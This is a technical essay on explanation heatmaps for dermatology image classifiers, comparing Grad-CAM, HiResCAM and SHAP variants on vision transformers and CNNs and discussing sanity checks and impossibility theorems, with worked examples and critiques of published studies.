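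Grad-CAM can also use an earlier layer of a ViT without losing resolution, since every layer has the same number of patches. Tokens in earlier layers have mixed less with others, so they represent their own patches better. But the channel weights then have to summarise more of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues call each weight a partial linearisation of everything that follows the chosen layer, and a linear summary of six layers is likely to be cruder than a summary of one. I know of no general rule for making this trade-off, so it is sensible to make maps from two or three layers and report whether the conclusion changes.

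The map also depends on where within a layer the tokens are taken. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by the token entries, so the background patches with unusually long vectors, described earlier, can dominate a map made from a layer's raw output. Taking the tokens after the normalisation step weakens this effect, because they then have similar lengths. Normalisation doesn't change what the tokens contain, though, so a hot spot on one of these patches is still hard to interpret.

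### What averaging the gradients hides

Step 3 gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, although the gradient can differ between positions, even in sign. The following example has one channel and two positions, with gradients of the melanoma score.

| | Lesion | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | +3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | 1 | 2 |
| Activation × own gradient | 3 | −2 |
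| The same after ReLU | 3 | 0 |

The average gradient is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the activations and peaks on the ruler. But the gradient at the ruler is negative, so more of this pattern there would lower the melanoma score. A developer who saw the Grad-CAM map would wrongly suspect that this channel uses the ruler as a shortcut to melanoma. If the signs were reversed (−3 at the lesion and +1 at the ruler), the average would be −1 and the ReLU would blank the whole map. The ruler would then raise the melanoma score, but the map would not show this shortcut.

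Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies every activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels:

map(i, j) = Σ_k ∂s/∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j)

It produces the last two rows of the table and takes no more computation than Grad-CAM.

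This map is provably faithful if the network is a CNN with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, and HiResCAM uses that convolutional layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradients are the weights, so each product in the HiResCAM formula is one of the terms in that sum. In the example, the two positions contribute exactly 3 − 2 = 1 to the score. The Grad-CAM values add up to 3, which corresponds to nothing in the model. The proof does not hold for either method if the network ends with two or more fully connected layers.

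Many CNNs, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average each channel over all positions before the final layer. Every position in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. Dagnaw and colleagues used a ResNet50. If they kept its usual pooling and final layer and applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, the flaw in gradient averaging would not explain why some of their heatmaps highlight areas outside the lesion.

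Draelos and Carin wrote only about CNNs, but their algebra can also be applied to ViTs. In a ViT that reads the diagnosis from the class token, the patch tokens before the final attention step pass through a softmax, a feed-forward layer and further normalisation, so the score is not a weighted sum of their entries and the proof does not apply. At the end of the network, the score is a weighted sum of the class token's entries, but the patch tokens are no longer used. A ViT that averages its normalised patch tokens and applies one linear layer meets the algebraic condition, so the two methods agree again.

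Even then, the guarantee applies to tokens, not areas of skin. Draelos and Carin accept stretching the small map over the image because typical CNNs preserve spatial relationships. But in a vision transformer, attention can move information about a ruler into a lesion token many layers before the last. Even a map that perfectly explained the last layer's tokens would then attribute the ruler's influence to the lesion.

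### Grad-CAM before the final attention step

At the layer that Presacan and colleagues chose, it is possible to work out what averaging removes. For a single head, let a_j be the class token's attention weight on patch j and v_j the value vector of that patch. Let g be the gradient of the melanoma score with respect to the head's output for the class token. Leaving constants aside, the part of the gradient that runs through the value vectors leads to these results:

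HiResCAM: a_j (g · v_j),  Grad-CAM: ā (g · v_j)

Here ā is the average attention weight over all patches. Grad-CAM therefore replaces each patch's attention weight with ā, and the map shows how much each patch could contribute to the class score, regardless of how much the class token attended to it.

The gradient has a second part, which runs through the keys, because changing a patch also changes the attention weights. This part sums to zero over all 197 tokens, since softmax weights always sum to one. Averaging over the 196 patches therefore removes most of it, unless the class token's attention weight on itself is large.

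The two patches from the section on attention maps show the size of the effect. Patch A had an attention weight of 0.8 and patch B had a weight of 0.1, but at full weight, A's value vector would raise the melanoma score by 0.2 and B's would raise it by 6.

| Map | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 2.70 |
| HiResCAM, value part only | 0.16 | 0.60 |

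The attention map understates patch B, as before, while Grad-CAM makes it look thirty times as important as patch A, when it actually contributes just under four times as much. The two maps can differ completely for the same prediction because each leaves out one factor of the product. With several heads, Grad-CAM uses each head's average weight, so it keeps some information about attention, but still none about the individual patch.

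HiResCAM seems the better default here because it keeps each patch's weight, but it is still only a local approximation on such a ViT, and its maps may look worse. Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on everyday photographs, using CNNs that met the conditions of their proof. Crowdworkers mostly judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. The Grad-CAM highlights also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, so they looked more plausible even though they were less faithful to the model.

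In their comparison on chest CT scans, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs in the same scans with the same model. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have wrongly concluded that the model was relying on areas outside the lungs, and rejected it.

Grad-CAM++, another common variant, does not solve this problem because it still gives each channel a single weight. It drops negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which higher-order derivatives determine how much each position counts. In the lesion and ruler example, only the gradient of +3 remains, so the channel's weight is positive and the map still peaks on the ruler.

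Other methods with similar names differ more from Grad-CAM. Score-CAM uses no gradients, and AblationCAM removes channels and measures the effect on the class score. EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern in the channels without using a class score, so it isn't class-specific. In the cell images of Presacan and colleagues, it highlighted the whole cell, while Grad-CAM and AblationCAM highlighted smaller structures.

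### Few cells and a full colour scale

A heatmap cannot show anything smaller than the cells of its grid. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that their 14 × 14 maps missed bicycles in some photographs because the frames were too thin. Hairs and ruler ticks pose the same problem in dermoscopy, because a cell that contains one may be mostly skin.

Sonuç and colleagues worked with a far coarser grid. They shrank the HAM10000 images to 48 by 48 pixels to save computation, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 patches. Each cell of their heatmaps covers about 200 by 150 pixels of the original, so the centre cell could hold most of a small lesion. They nevertheless report that the map for a melanoma highlights the "pigmented and structurally irregular portions of the lesion", and conclude that the model relies mainly on clinically relevant features rather than background artefacts. A nine-cell map can't support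 that conclusion, because it is too coarse to separate an irregular border from the skin next to it. It can suggest that the middle of the picture mattered more than the corners.

The same team also trained the model on 224-pixel images, which would have given 196 heatmap cells. Accuracy rose only from 95.02% to 95.78%, while training took 6.5 hours instead of 45 minutes. The extra training time may not be worthwhile for accuracy alone, but it is easier to justify if the heatmaps are meant to be interpreted.

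Interpolation hides how coarse a map is. If the value of one cell is 1 and its neighbour's is 0, the software draws a smooth transition between their centres, and the contour can seem, by chance, to follow the edge of a lesion. Showing the cells as plain squares, at least in a supplement, would prevent this misreading.

Rescaling causes a separate problem. Sonuç and colleagues use min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the range:

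displayed value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

As with attention maps, rescaling each Grad-CAM map to the full colour range makes even trivial differences look large. It also hides the map's absolute strength. If the melanoma map peaks at 3 and the nevus map for the same image peaks at 0.03, both will show an equally red spot.

Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 discards information that can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a model's five highest-ranked classes and used a threshold on each map's maximum to decide whether the object was in the photograph. This would be impossible if every maximum were 1. A shared colour scale keeps maps of different diagnoses comparable when they come from the same image, layer and model.

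### Maps that cover part of a system

Many recent skin classifiers combine a ViT with other components, and a Grad-CAM map covers only the part in which the programmer computed it. In the system of Sonuç and colleagues, for example, a ViT turns the image into 768 numbers, and a small network turns the patient's age, sex and lesion site into another 32. The team first trained a softmax classifier on all 800 numbers. They then passed the same numbers to a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a final model combined the two outputs into the diagnosis.

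The heatmaps explain the prediction of the softmax classifier, because the final ensemble has no gradients to trace back to the image. Sonuç and colleagues state this, and add that the labels "correct" and "misclassified" beside their maps also refer to the softmax classifier. The reported accuracy is 95.02% for the softmax classifier and 98.55% for the ensemble, so the two must disagree on at least 3.5% of the images, and the heatmaps for those images explain a prediction that the ensemble did not make.

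These accuracy figures need caution because they probably come from a balanced test set, not the one the paper describes, which has naturally uneven class sizes. The described test set has 167 melanomas, but no whole number of correct answers out of 167 gives the reported melanoma sensitivity of 97.32%. The ensemble's accuracy also equals the plain average of its seven class sensitivities, as it would if all classes were the same size.

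The map also leaves out the patient data. Adding age, sex and lesion site raised the softmax classifier's accuracy from 90.27% to 95.02%, so they changed the diagnosis in some cases. A heatmap centred on the lesion would not show a clinician that the diagnosis depended on the lesion being on the face. Showing the stored cases most similar to the new one would explain the nearest-neighbour part more directly.

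For systems with two image branches, readers also need to know which branch the map describes. In *Automated skin cancer detection using MedFusionNet*, Naeem, Yang and colleagues (2025) run each picture through a ConvNeXt (a modern CNN) and a ViT side by side, and merge the results with learned weights. They give the standard Grad-CAM formulas, but in describing their method they don't name the branch or the layer they used. If the maps come from the ConvNeXt, they omit whatever the ViT contributed.

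This omission could be large. On HAM10000, the complete model reached an accuracy of 98.80%, compared with 97.10% without the ViT and 96.80% without the ConvNeXt. Either branch alone is nearly as accurate as the complete model, so a map from one branch could look sensible even if the other branch determined the prediction. Naeem and colleagues warn that their maps are descriptive and not definitive proof of the model's reasoning, but they also write that the maps confirm a focus on clinically significant regions.

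*Enhanced early skin cancer detection through fusion of vision transformer and CNN* (Halawani, Senan and colleagues, 2025) describes merging a DenseNet branch and a transformer branch by addition. Each branch's contribution is still unclear from the gradient alone, because both receive exactly the same gradient at the point where they are added. A developer can instead replace one branch's output with its average over many images and measure how much the melanoma score changes. To find out whether a ruler influenced the final diagnosis, the developer has to change the ruler in the image and rerun the entire system, including any ensemble at the end.

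## Using SHAP instead

SHAP hides parts of the image, runs the model again and records how the output changes. It then divides the model's output for one diagnosis among the image regions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The basic method needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain a whole system, including a final ensemble that has no gradients.

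### Dividing a prediction between two regions

Suppose a picture contains only a lesion and an ink mark, and the melanoma probability depends on which of them are present.

| Regions present | Melanoma probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Lesion only | 0.5 |
| Ink only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the ink first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. Adding it after the lesion raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. The Shapley value averages the gains over all possible orders, so the ink gets 0.3. The lesion adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so it gets 0.5.

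For N regions, the share of region i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other regions, and v(S) is the model's output when only the regions in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) gives four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

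- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the output with all regions and the output with none. Here, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.1.
- Symmetry: two regions that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Null player: a region that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its shares are the sums of theirs.

Medical papers often cite a different list of properties. *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026), which covers oral lesions, lists local accuracy (another name for efficiency), consistency and missingness.

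These properties guarantee that the numbers in the table are divided fairly, but not that the numbers themselves are sensible. For example, attention flow, described earlier, is also a Shapley value, but the payoff it divides is the flow through the attention weights, and the calculation never uses the model's output.

Dividing the score among regions also hides interactions. The lesion adds 0.4 on its own and the ink adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The Shapley value gives each region half of the extra 0.2, so the map can't show that the lesion and ink together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

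### What an absent region looks like

A classifier normally takes a complete image, so hiding a region means replacing it with something else. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) mentions zeros, which usually appear black, and the dataset average. Other possible replacements are blurred pixels, pieces of other images and healthy skin.

Suppose a developer keeps the same picture and model and changes only the filling. The four probabilities in the table become 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the lesion now raises the probability by 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the order, so its share is the average, 0.35. Adding the ink raises it by 0.1 or 0.2, so the ink's share falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

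Both answers are correct. The first explains the rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second explains the rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Readers therefore need to know what filled the hidden parts of the picture to interpret a SHAP map, and authors should print the model's output for the fully hidden picture beside the map. Deletion tests, discussed below, also depend on the choice of filling.

Filling regions with healthy skin is attractive because it matches a question a dermatologist might ask. *DFU-GCNet*, a model for diabetic foot ulcers, uses SHAP with healthy skin as the reference. However, if the reference skin is pale and the patient's skin is dark, SHAP may assign a share of the prediction to the patient's normal skin only because it differs from the reference. Filling each region with skin from elsewhere in the same picture would reduce this.

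### Too many subsets

Computing exact SHAP values requires running the model once for each subset of image regions. Two regions need four runs, but the 196 patches of a standard ViT would need 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹. Several methods avoid running every subset.

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer regions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) divides everyday photographs into a 4 × 4 grid, which gives 16 regions and 65,536 subsets, few enough to compute exact values for a ViT and check faster estimates against them. *ShapleyOG* (2026) also includes 16-region tests, with a ViT and with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. In a 224-pixel image, each cell is 56 pixels wide and covers about 12 patches. An estimator that works well with 16 regions may need far more runs for 196 patches.

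Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so their outlines can follow a lesion or a pen mark. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* divides each HAM10000 image into 50 superpixels for LIME, a related method that also hides regions, and runs the model on 2,000 altered copies of each image. Fifty superpixels still have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so SHAP would need sampling here too.

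Kernel SHAP combines sampling with a weighted regression. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and looks for the shares that best fit this equation:

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ φ_i, summed over the regions i in S

The regions' shares must also add up to the difference in the model's output between the complete picture and the fully hidden one. A subset of s of the N regions gets a weight proportional to (s − 1)! (N − s − 1)!, so very small and very large subsets count most. These subsets show most clearly what one region does by itself, or what the picture loses without it.

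In the first example, the lesion alone adds 0.4 and the ink alone adds 0.2. These sum to 0.6, but the shares must sum to 0.8. The best fit raises each by 0.1, giving 0.5 and 0.3, which are the exact Shapley values. The regression always gives the exact values when it includes every subset. LIME also fits a regression to altered copies, but it normally uses other weights, so its numbers lack the Shapley guarantees.

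Kernel SHAP gives noisy shares when the sample is small. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, measured how long it took to converge on a ViT with 196 patches. Even an accelerated version, which ran each subset of patches together with its complement, needed about 300,000 to 1.2 million model runs, or 30 minutes to 2 hours, for one photograph. Someone who uses a few thousand runs should repeat the calculation with a different random sample and see whether the map changes.

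Gradient-based variants are much faster. GradientExplainer, part of the standard SHAP software, blends a baseline picture b gradually into the real picture x. It averages the gradient over points along the way and multiplies it by the difference between the two pictures:

φ_j ≈ average of (x_j − b_j) × ∂f/∂x_j, taken at b + α(x − b) for α from 0 to 1

The calculation usually also averages over several baselines. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* (Sravani and Koppu, 2026) uses GradientExplainer for an ensemble of three vision transformers trained on HAM10000. Unlike Kernel SHAP, GradientExplainer never hides a region, so the two generally give different values, although both appear as "SHAP" in papers.

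Because of the factor (x_j − b_j), a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the model uses it. With a black baseline, the darkest parts of a melanoma would get almost no attribution, even if they were the main reason for the diagnosis.

### A learned estimator for vision transformers

Covert and colleagues made Shapley values fast to compute for a ViT by training two additional networks. They first changed how the model handles missing patches. In each layer, they set the attention scores for a hidden patch to a large negative number before the softmax, so its attention weights become zero. This attention masking doesn't require filling in the patch, because the other tokens receive nothing from it.

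However, an ordinary ViT isn't trained on pictures with most of their patches missing, so the team trained a copy of the classifier on randomly masked pictures to reproduce the original model's predictions for the complete ones. Most ways of hiding patches worked reasonably well when less than a quarter of the picture was missing, but beyond that, predictions drifted without the extra training. A copy trained with patches set to zero did about as well as one trained with attention masking, so the training seems to have mattered more than the masking method.

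The second network, the explainer, is another ViT that returns one share per patch for every class. Training uses the Kernel SHAP regression as the error measure, so it needs no correct Shapley values as examples. The team proved that reducing this error also lowers an upper limit on the explainer's average distance from the true values. The explainer took 0.8 days to train on everyday photographs and 2.5 days on X-rays of bones and joints. It then produced a map in about 10 milliseconds. The original Kernel SHAP needed roughly 120,000 runs to reach the same accuracy.

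The table gives results for 1,000 X-rays that the classifier had labelled abnormal. Insertion restores patches in order of importance, and deletion removes them in the same order. Each number is the average probability of the correct class over these steps. A good map should score high on insertion and low on deletion.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.890 | 0.592 |
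| Attention rollout | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Learned Shapley values | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Random order | 0.849 | 0.847 |

The learned values had a smaller lead on everyday photographs, scoring 0.691 on deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.779 for the next best method, the 2020 technique of Chefer and colleagues. The learned values had a clearer lead on maps of classes other than the correct one, where they averaged 0.093 on insertion (higher is better), compared with 0.023 for the nearest competitor. Many of the other methods gave similar maps for every class.

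These tests are somewhat biased towards the learned values, because the same retrained classifier supplied the payoffs and scored the maps. On the photographs, the team ran a similar test with a separately trained model, and the learned values still came out ahead. The maps are also only estimates. On 100 photographs, their correlation with converged Kernel SHAP was just under 0.8, and the converged values did better on deletion, at 0.589.

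Covert and colleagues did not test skin images. A dermatology group using their method would have to train both extra networks on its own data, then check the explainer against Kernel SHAP on a sample of images that includes unusual lesions. The software forces the shares to add up to the right total, but the heatmap would still look normal if the individual shares were wrong.

### What a signed, additive map adds

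SHAP values can be positive or negative, so a region that lowers the melanoma probability can appear in a different colour from one that raises it. Standard Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout give regions that lower the probability a value of zero.

*A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* shows why this is useful, although it uses LIME. It presents the first test case from each of four diagnostic classes. The model correctly classified the nevus and the basal cell carcinoma, but in both cases the core of the lesion counted against the diagnosis and the surrounding skin supported it. The filling of hidden regions might explain this, or the model might have learned a shortcut. Either way, a developer has a specific finding to investigate that a map of positive evidence alone would not show.

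The shares are also in units of probability. A value of 0.3 for the ink means that it accounts for an increase of 0.3 in the melanoma probability between the hidden picture and the complete one. The values from gradient attention rollout have no comparable meaning. Because the probabilities of all diagnoses sum to one, each region's shares sum to zero across the diagnoses. If the ink raises the melanoma probability by 0.3, it lowers the probabilities of the other diagnoses by 0.3 in total, and the maps show which ones fall.

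Skin papers don't always take advantage of this. *CHASHNIt for enhancing skin disease classification using GAN augmented hybrid model* compares SHAP with LIME by checking which map covers the visibly affected skin, which tests plausibility. *Explainable depth-wise and channel-wise fusion models for multi-class skin lesion classification* judges SHAP maps against the ABCD rule for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). One model's map for a melanoma is scattered over the lesion and healthy skin, and the paper concludes that the model failed to learn the structural signs of malignancy.

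That conclusion may be right, but the scatter could also come from the method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that SHAP can look noisy or biologically implausible when applied to raw pixels, and calls its use on whole images experimental. Comparing repeated runs, or computing shares for larger regions, would help distinguish noise in the estimate from a fault in the model.

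### Unnatural pictures and correlated regions

Most of the images that Kernel SHAP gives the model are unlike anything in its training data, such as half a mole among grey squares, or a pen mark with no mole. The model still returns a probability, but the squares may have caused it. If so, the SHAP values correctly divide up an output that has little to do with skin.

Retraining on masked pictures, as Covert and colleagues did, is a good answer to this objection, but it has a drawback. The retrained copy learns to return the prediction that the original model would give *on average*, given the visible patches. When regions are correlated, its output can therefore reflect what is in the hidden patches.

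Suppose a classifier ignores ink, but the clinic marks mostly suspicious moles. The retrained copy gives a melanoma probability of 0.3 with nothing visible and 0.9 whenever the lesion is visible. With only the ink visible, it gives 0.7, because the hidden mole is probably suspicious. Revealing the ink therefore adds 0.4 when the lesion is hidden and 0 when it is visible. The ink's share is the average of these, 0.2, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses ink as a shortcut. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers which show that this version of SHAP can give large shares to irrelevant features.

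If the developer fills hidden regions with clean skin and runs the original classifier, the ink gets a SHAP value of zero, as it should. This filling seems better for finding shortcuts, even though some of the pictures look odd, because the developer wants to know what the classifier relies on, not how often ink and melanoma occur together.

Correlation between patches also affects how a map looks. If 40 patches of a mole carry much the same information, SHAP splits the credit among them and each looks pale, while an ink mark that fits in one patch gets all its credit there and looks intense. Adding up the values over the whole lesion allows a fairer comparison. *O-Shap* argues that some of the Shapley axioms are unsuitable for images and proposes a version based on the Owen value, which divides the credit among groups of regions first and then within each group.

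### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more basic objection, asking whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. Their results apply to every method that is both complete (the efficiency property) and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, the single-baseline relative of GradientExplainer.

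Suppose two models have a single input feature, the darkness of an ink mark, which runs from 0 (no ink) to 1. The picture has a darkness of 0.6, and the baseline is 0. Model A gives a melanoma probability of 0.5 at every darkness. Model B also gives 0.5 at darknesses of 0 and 0.6, but it gives 0.4 at a darkness of 0.5 and 0.6 at a darkness of 0.7. With one feature, the SHAP value is the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline, so it is zero for both models and doesn't show that model B is sensitive to ink.

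The general theorem mainly assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the picture and any attribution, the family contains a model that has both, so no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. In the worst case, a rule's sensitivity (the chance of detecting a model that responds to the feature) and specificity (the chance of clearing one that doesn't) add up to at most 1, the same as a coin flip.

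This rules out two common inferences, at least without further evidence: that a value of zero means the model is insensitive to a feature, and that a positive value means increasing the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem doesn't show that SHAP divides the output wrongly, and it has exceptions. If the model is linear, for example, the attributions do reveal how it behaves.

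The theorem covers the worst possible model, and training may produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real networks. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range in three standard datasets of small images, and SHAP performed close to random guessing. But so did every other method, including plain gradients, and a single pixel matters much less than a whole region, so I would not conclude much from this about a SHAP map of superpixels.

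A stronger reply is that users of heatmaps often want to know what happens when a region disappears rather than changes slightly. If each region can only be present or absent, the theorem as stated doesn't apply, because it needs features with more than a few possible values. Covert and colleagues' deletion results also suggest that Shapley values carry useful information about what happens when patches disappear.

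Averaging over subsets can still mislead. Suppose the melanoma probability is 0.4 with neither region, 0.1 with only the ink, 0.6 with only the lesion and 0.9 with both. Adding the ink before the lesion lowers the probability by 0.3, and adding it after the lesion raises it by 0.3, so the ink's SHAP value, the average of these two changes, is zero. Yet removing the ink from the actual picture would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

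Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model directly. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 runs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A developer who suspects the ink can begin with far fewer runs, by replacing it with clean skin in a few ways and comparing the outputs. SHAP is more useful when the developer doesn't yet know which regions to test.

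### Shares for age and lesion site

Many skin classifiers combine the image with patient data, and SHAP suits patient data better than pixels. There are usually only a few variables, each with a clear meaning, and SHAP can replace a left-out variable with values from other patients. For models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP computes each variable's share of the prediction efficiently, without sampling subsets.

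*Exploration in association between vitamin D and cutaneous melanoma* applies SHAP to a melanoma risk model that uses no images. Its inputs include vitamin D level, number of sunburns, age and sex. SHAP results are usually shown in a dot plot, which *Graph-Aware and Sequence-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Cancer Detection* explains for breast imaging. Each dot is one patient, its position shows the variable's share of that patient's prediction, and its colour shows the variable's value. The variables are then ranked by the average absolute size of their shares. A high rank for vitamin D would mean that the model relies on it, not that it protects against melanoma.

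Some papers, including *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection*, apply SHAP to measurements taken from the picture, such as a lesion's average colour or texture. The SHAP values can show which property mattered, but not where in the picture it appeared.

When a paper reports SHAP for a model that uses images and patient data, readers should check which part of the model the SHAP values cover. *AI-driven skin cancer detection from smartphone images* (El Mertahi, Ezzine and colleagues, 2025) uses a ViT for 2,298 photographs and XGBoost, a tree-based model, for the clinical data. A third model combines their predictions. A SHAP chart computed on XGBoost alone would not show how much weight the third model gave to XGBoost's prediction.

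El Mertahi and colleagues removed lesion site from the inputs so that the model would rely on the lesion's appearance. A SHAP chart for this model therefore can't show any effect of site, even if site would be useful to a dermatologist. Their list of removed variables does not include whether the lesion was biopsied. Clinicians mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, so the model could use this variable as a shortcut. If the variable stayed in the model, a SHAP chart could reveal the shortcut as a long bar labelled "biopsied", which a heatmap of the photograph would never show.

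The training data can also distort SHAP shares. Sonuç and colleagues balanced HAM10000 by generating synthetic patient records for the rarer diagnoses, which increased dermatofibroma from 115 records to 6,705. A SHAP share for age in that model would therefore partly reflect synthetic ages.

Developers can also measure the value of patient data by leaving it out and comparing accuracy. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* does this for a model that compares each lesion with the patient's other lesions. Without that comparison, the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random cancer above a random harmless lesion) fell from 0.967 to 0.956. This method shows how much the information helps across a dataset, but not how much it influenced one patient's result.

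SHAP can answer that question if the whole image counts as one player and age, sex and site as three more. Four players have only 16 subsets, so a developer can run them all through the complete system, including any final ensemble, and repeat this with several ways of filling in the missing inputs. In a made-up example, the melanoma probability rises from 0.10 to 0.75, with shares of 0.35 for the image, 0.25 for the site, 0.05 for age and zero for sex. A clinician would know from this that the site accounted for more than a third of the rise.

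## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

Every heatmap combines information from the model and the picture, and the picture can dominate. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular heatmaps look very much like the output of an edge detector run on the same photographs. An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it uses no model.

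This resemblance is especially dangerous in dermatology, because an irregular border is a warning sign of melanoma. A heatmap that outlines a mole may convince viewers that the model examined its border, but an edge detector would draw the same outline even if the model had learned nothing. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) warns of this misreading.

### Three cheap checks

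A developer can run these checks without any expert annotation:

1. Run the method twice on the same image, model and diagnosis, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the maps is noise from the method.
2. Replace the weights of the final classifier with random numbers and make the map again for the same diagnosis. Continue downwards one layer at a time until no trained weights are left. The map should lose its resemblance to the original.
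3. Train two or three models from different random starts, choose ones with equal accuracy, and compare their maps for images on which they give similar probabilities.

The usual way to compare two maps, A and B, is the structural similarity index (SSIM), computed in small windows and averaged:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean in a window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical maps score 1, and maps with unrelated patterns score close to 0. A score of 0.6 means little by itself, since maps of two different moles may be alike only because both peak in the centre. The developer therefore needs to compare it with the score for maps of different images, as a floor, and the score from the first check, as a ceiling.

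Last-layer attention and rollout do not use the classifier's weights, so the part of the second check that randomises the classifier leaves these maps unchanged, even though the diagnosis is now random. This matters for models such as PanDerm, whose developers mostly kept the pretrained network fixed and fitted only a linear classifier. A rollout map from a model trained this way cannot depend on anything the classifier learned about melanoma.

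### The methods that failed in 2018

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test and applied it to several networks, including a large CNN trained on everyday photographs. Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. It traces gradients back to the pixels, discarding negative ones along the way, and its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM, also failed, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

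On Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team randomised many layers, but positive and negative values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the team kept the signs and stayed much higher when they ignored them. Like GradientExplainer, the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline, so the input image stays visible in the map even when the gradients are random. With pale skin as the baseline, a dark mole would probably stand out on a map from either method, whatever the model had learned.

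Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Under SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

A second test in the same paper randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The team trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Grad-CAM maps changed, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a melanoma map looked the same after training on shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain how the lesion relates to the diagnosis.

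### Thirty melanoma classifiers

Young and colleagues ran all three checks on dermoscopic images. They took 6,017 pictures of nevi and melanomas from HAM10000, set aside 200 of each for testing, and trained 30 CNNs on different subsets with different settings. On average, the models had an area under the curve (AUC) of 85% and detected 87% of melanomas.

| Check | Grad-CAM | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
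| SSIM between two runs | 1 | 0.92 |
| Fall in SSIM across randomised layers | 23%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 4% | 17%, 3%, 5%, 3%, 7% |
| Average variation in SSIM across three models with an AUC of 85% | 20% | 20% |

Grad-CAM contains no random step, so its perfect score for repetition is no achievement. Kernel SHAP samples subsets of regions, which explains its 0.92.

The drops in SSIM under randomisation are probably successive, each measured from the previous step, because rerunning Kernel SHAP alone lowers SSIM by 8%, more than four of the five drops reported for it. If they are successive, they add up to about 35% for each method, and both methods' maps clearly depend on the weights. But Young and colleagues give no SSIM score for maps of different lesions, so it is hard to tell whether 35% is a lot.

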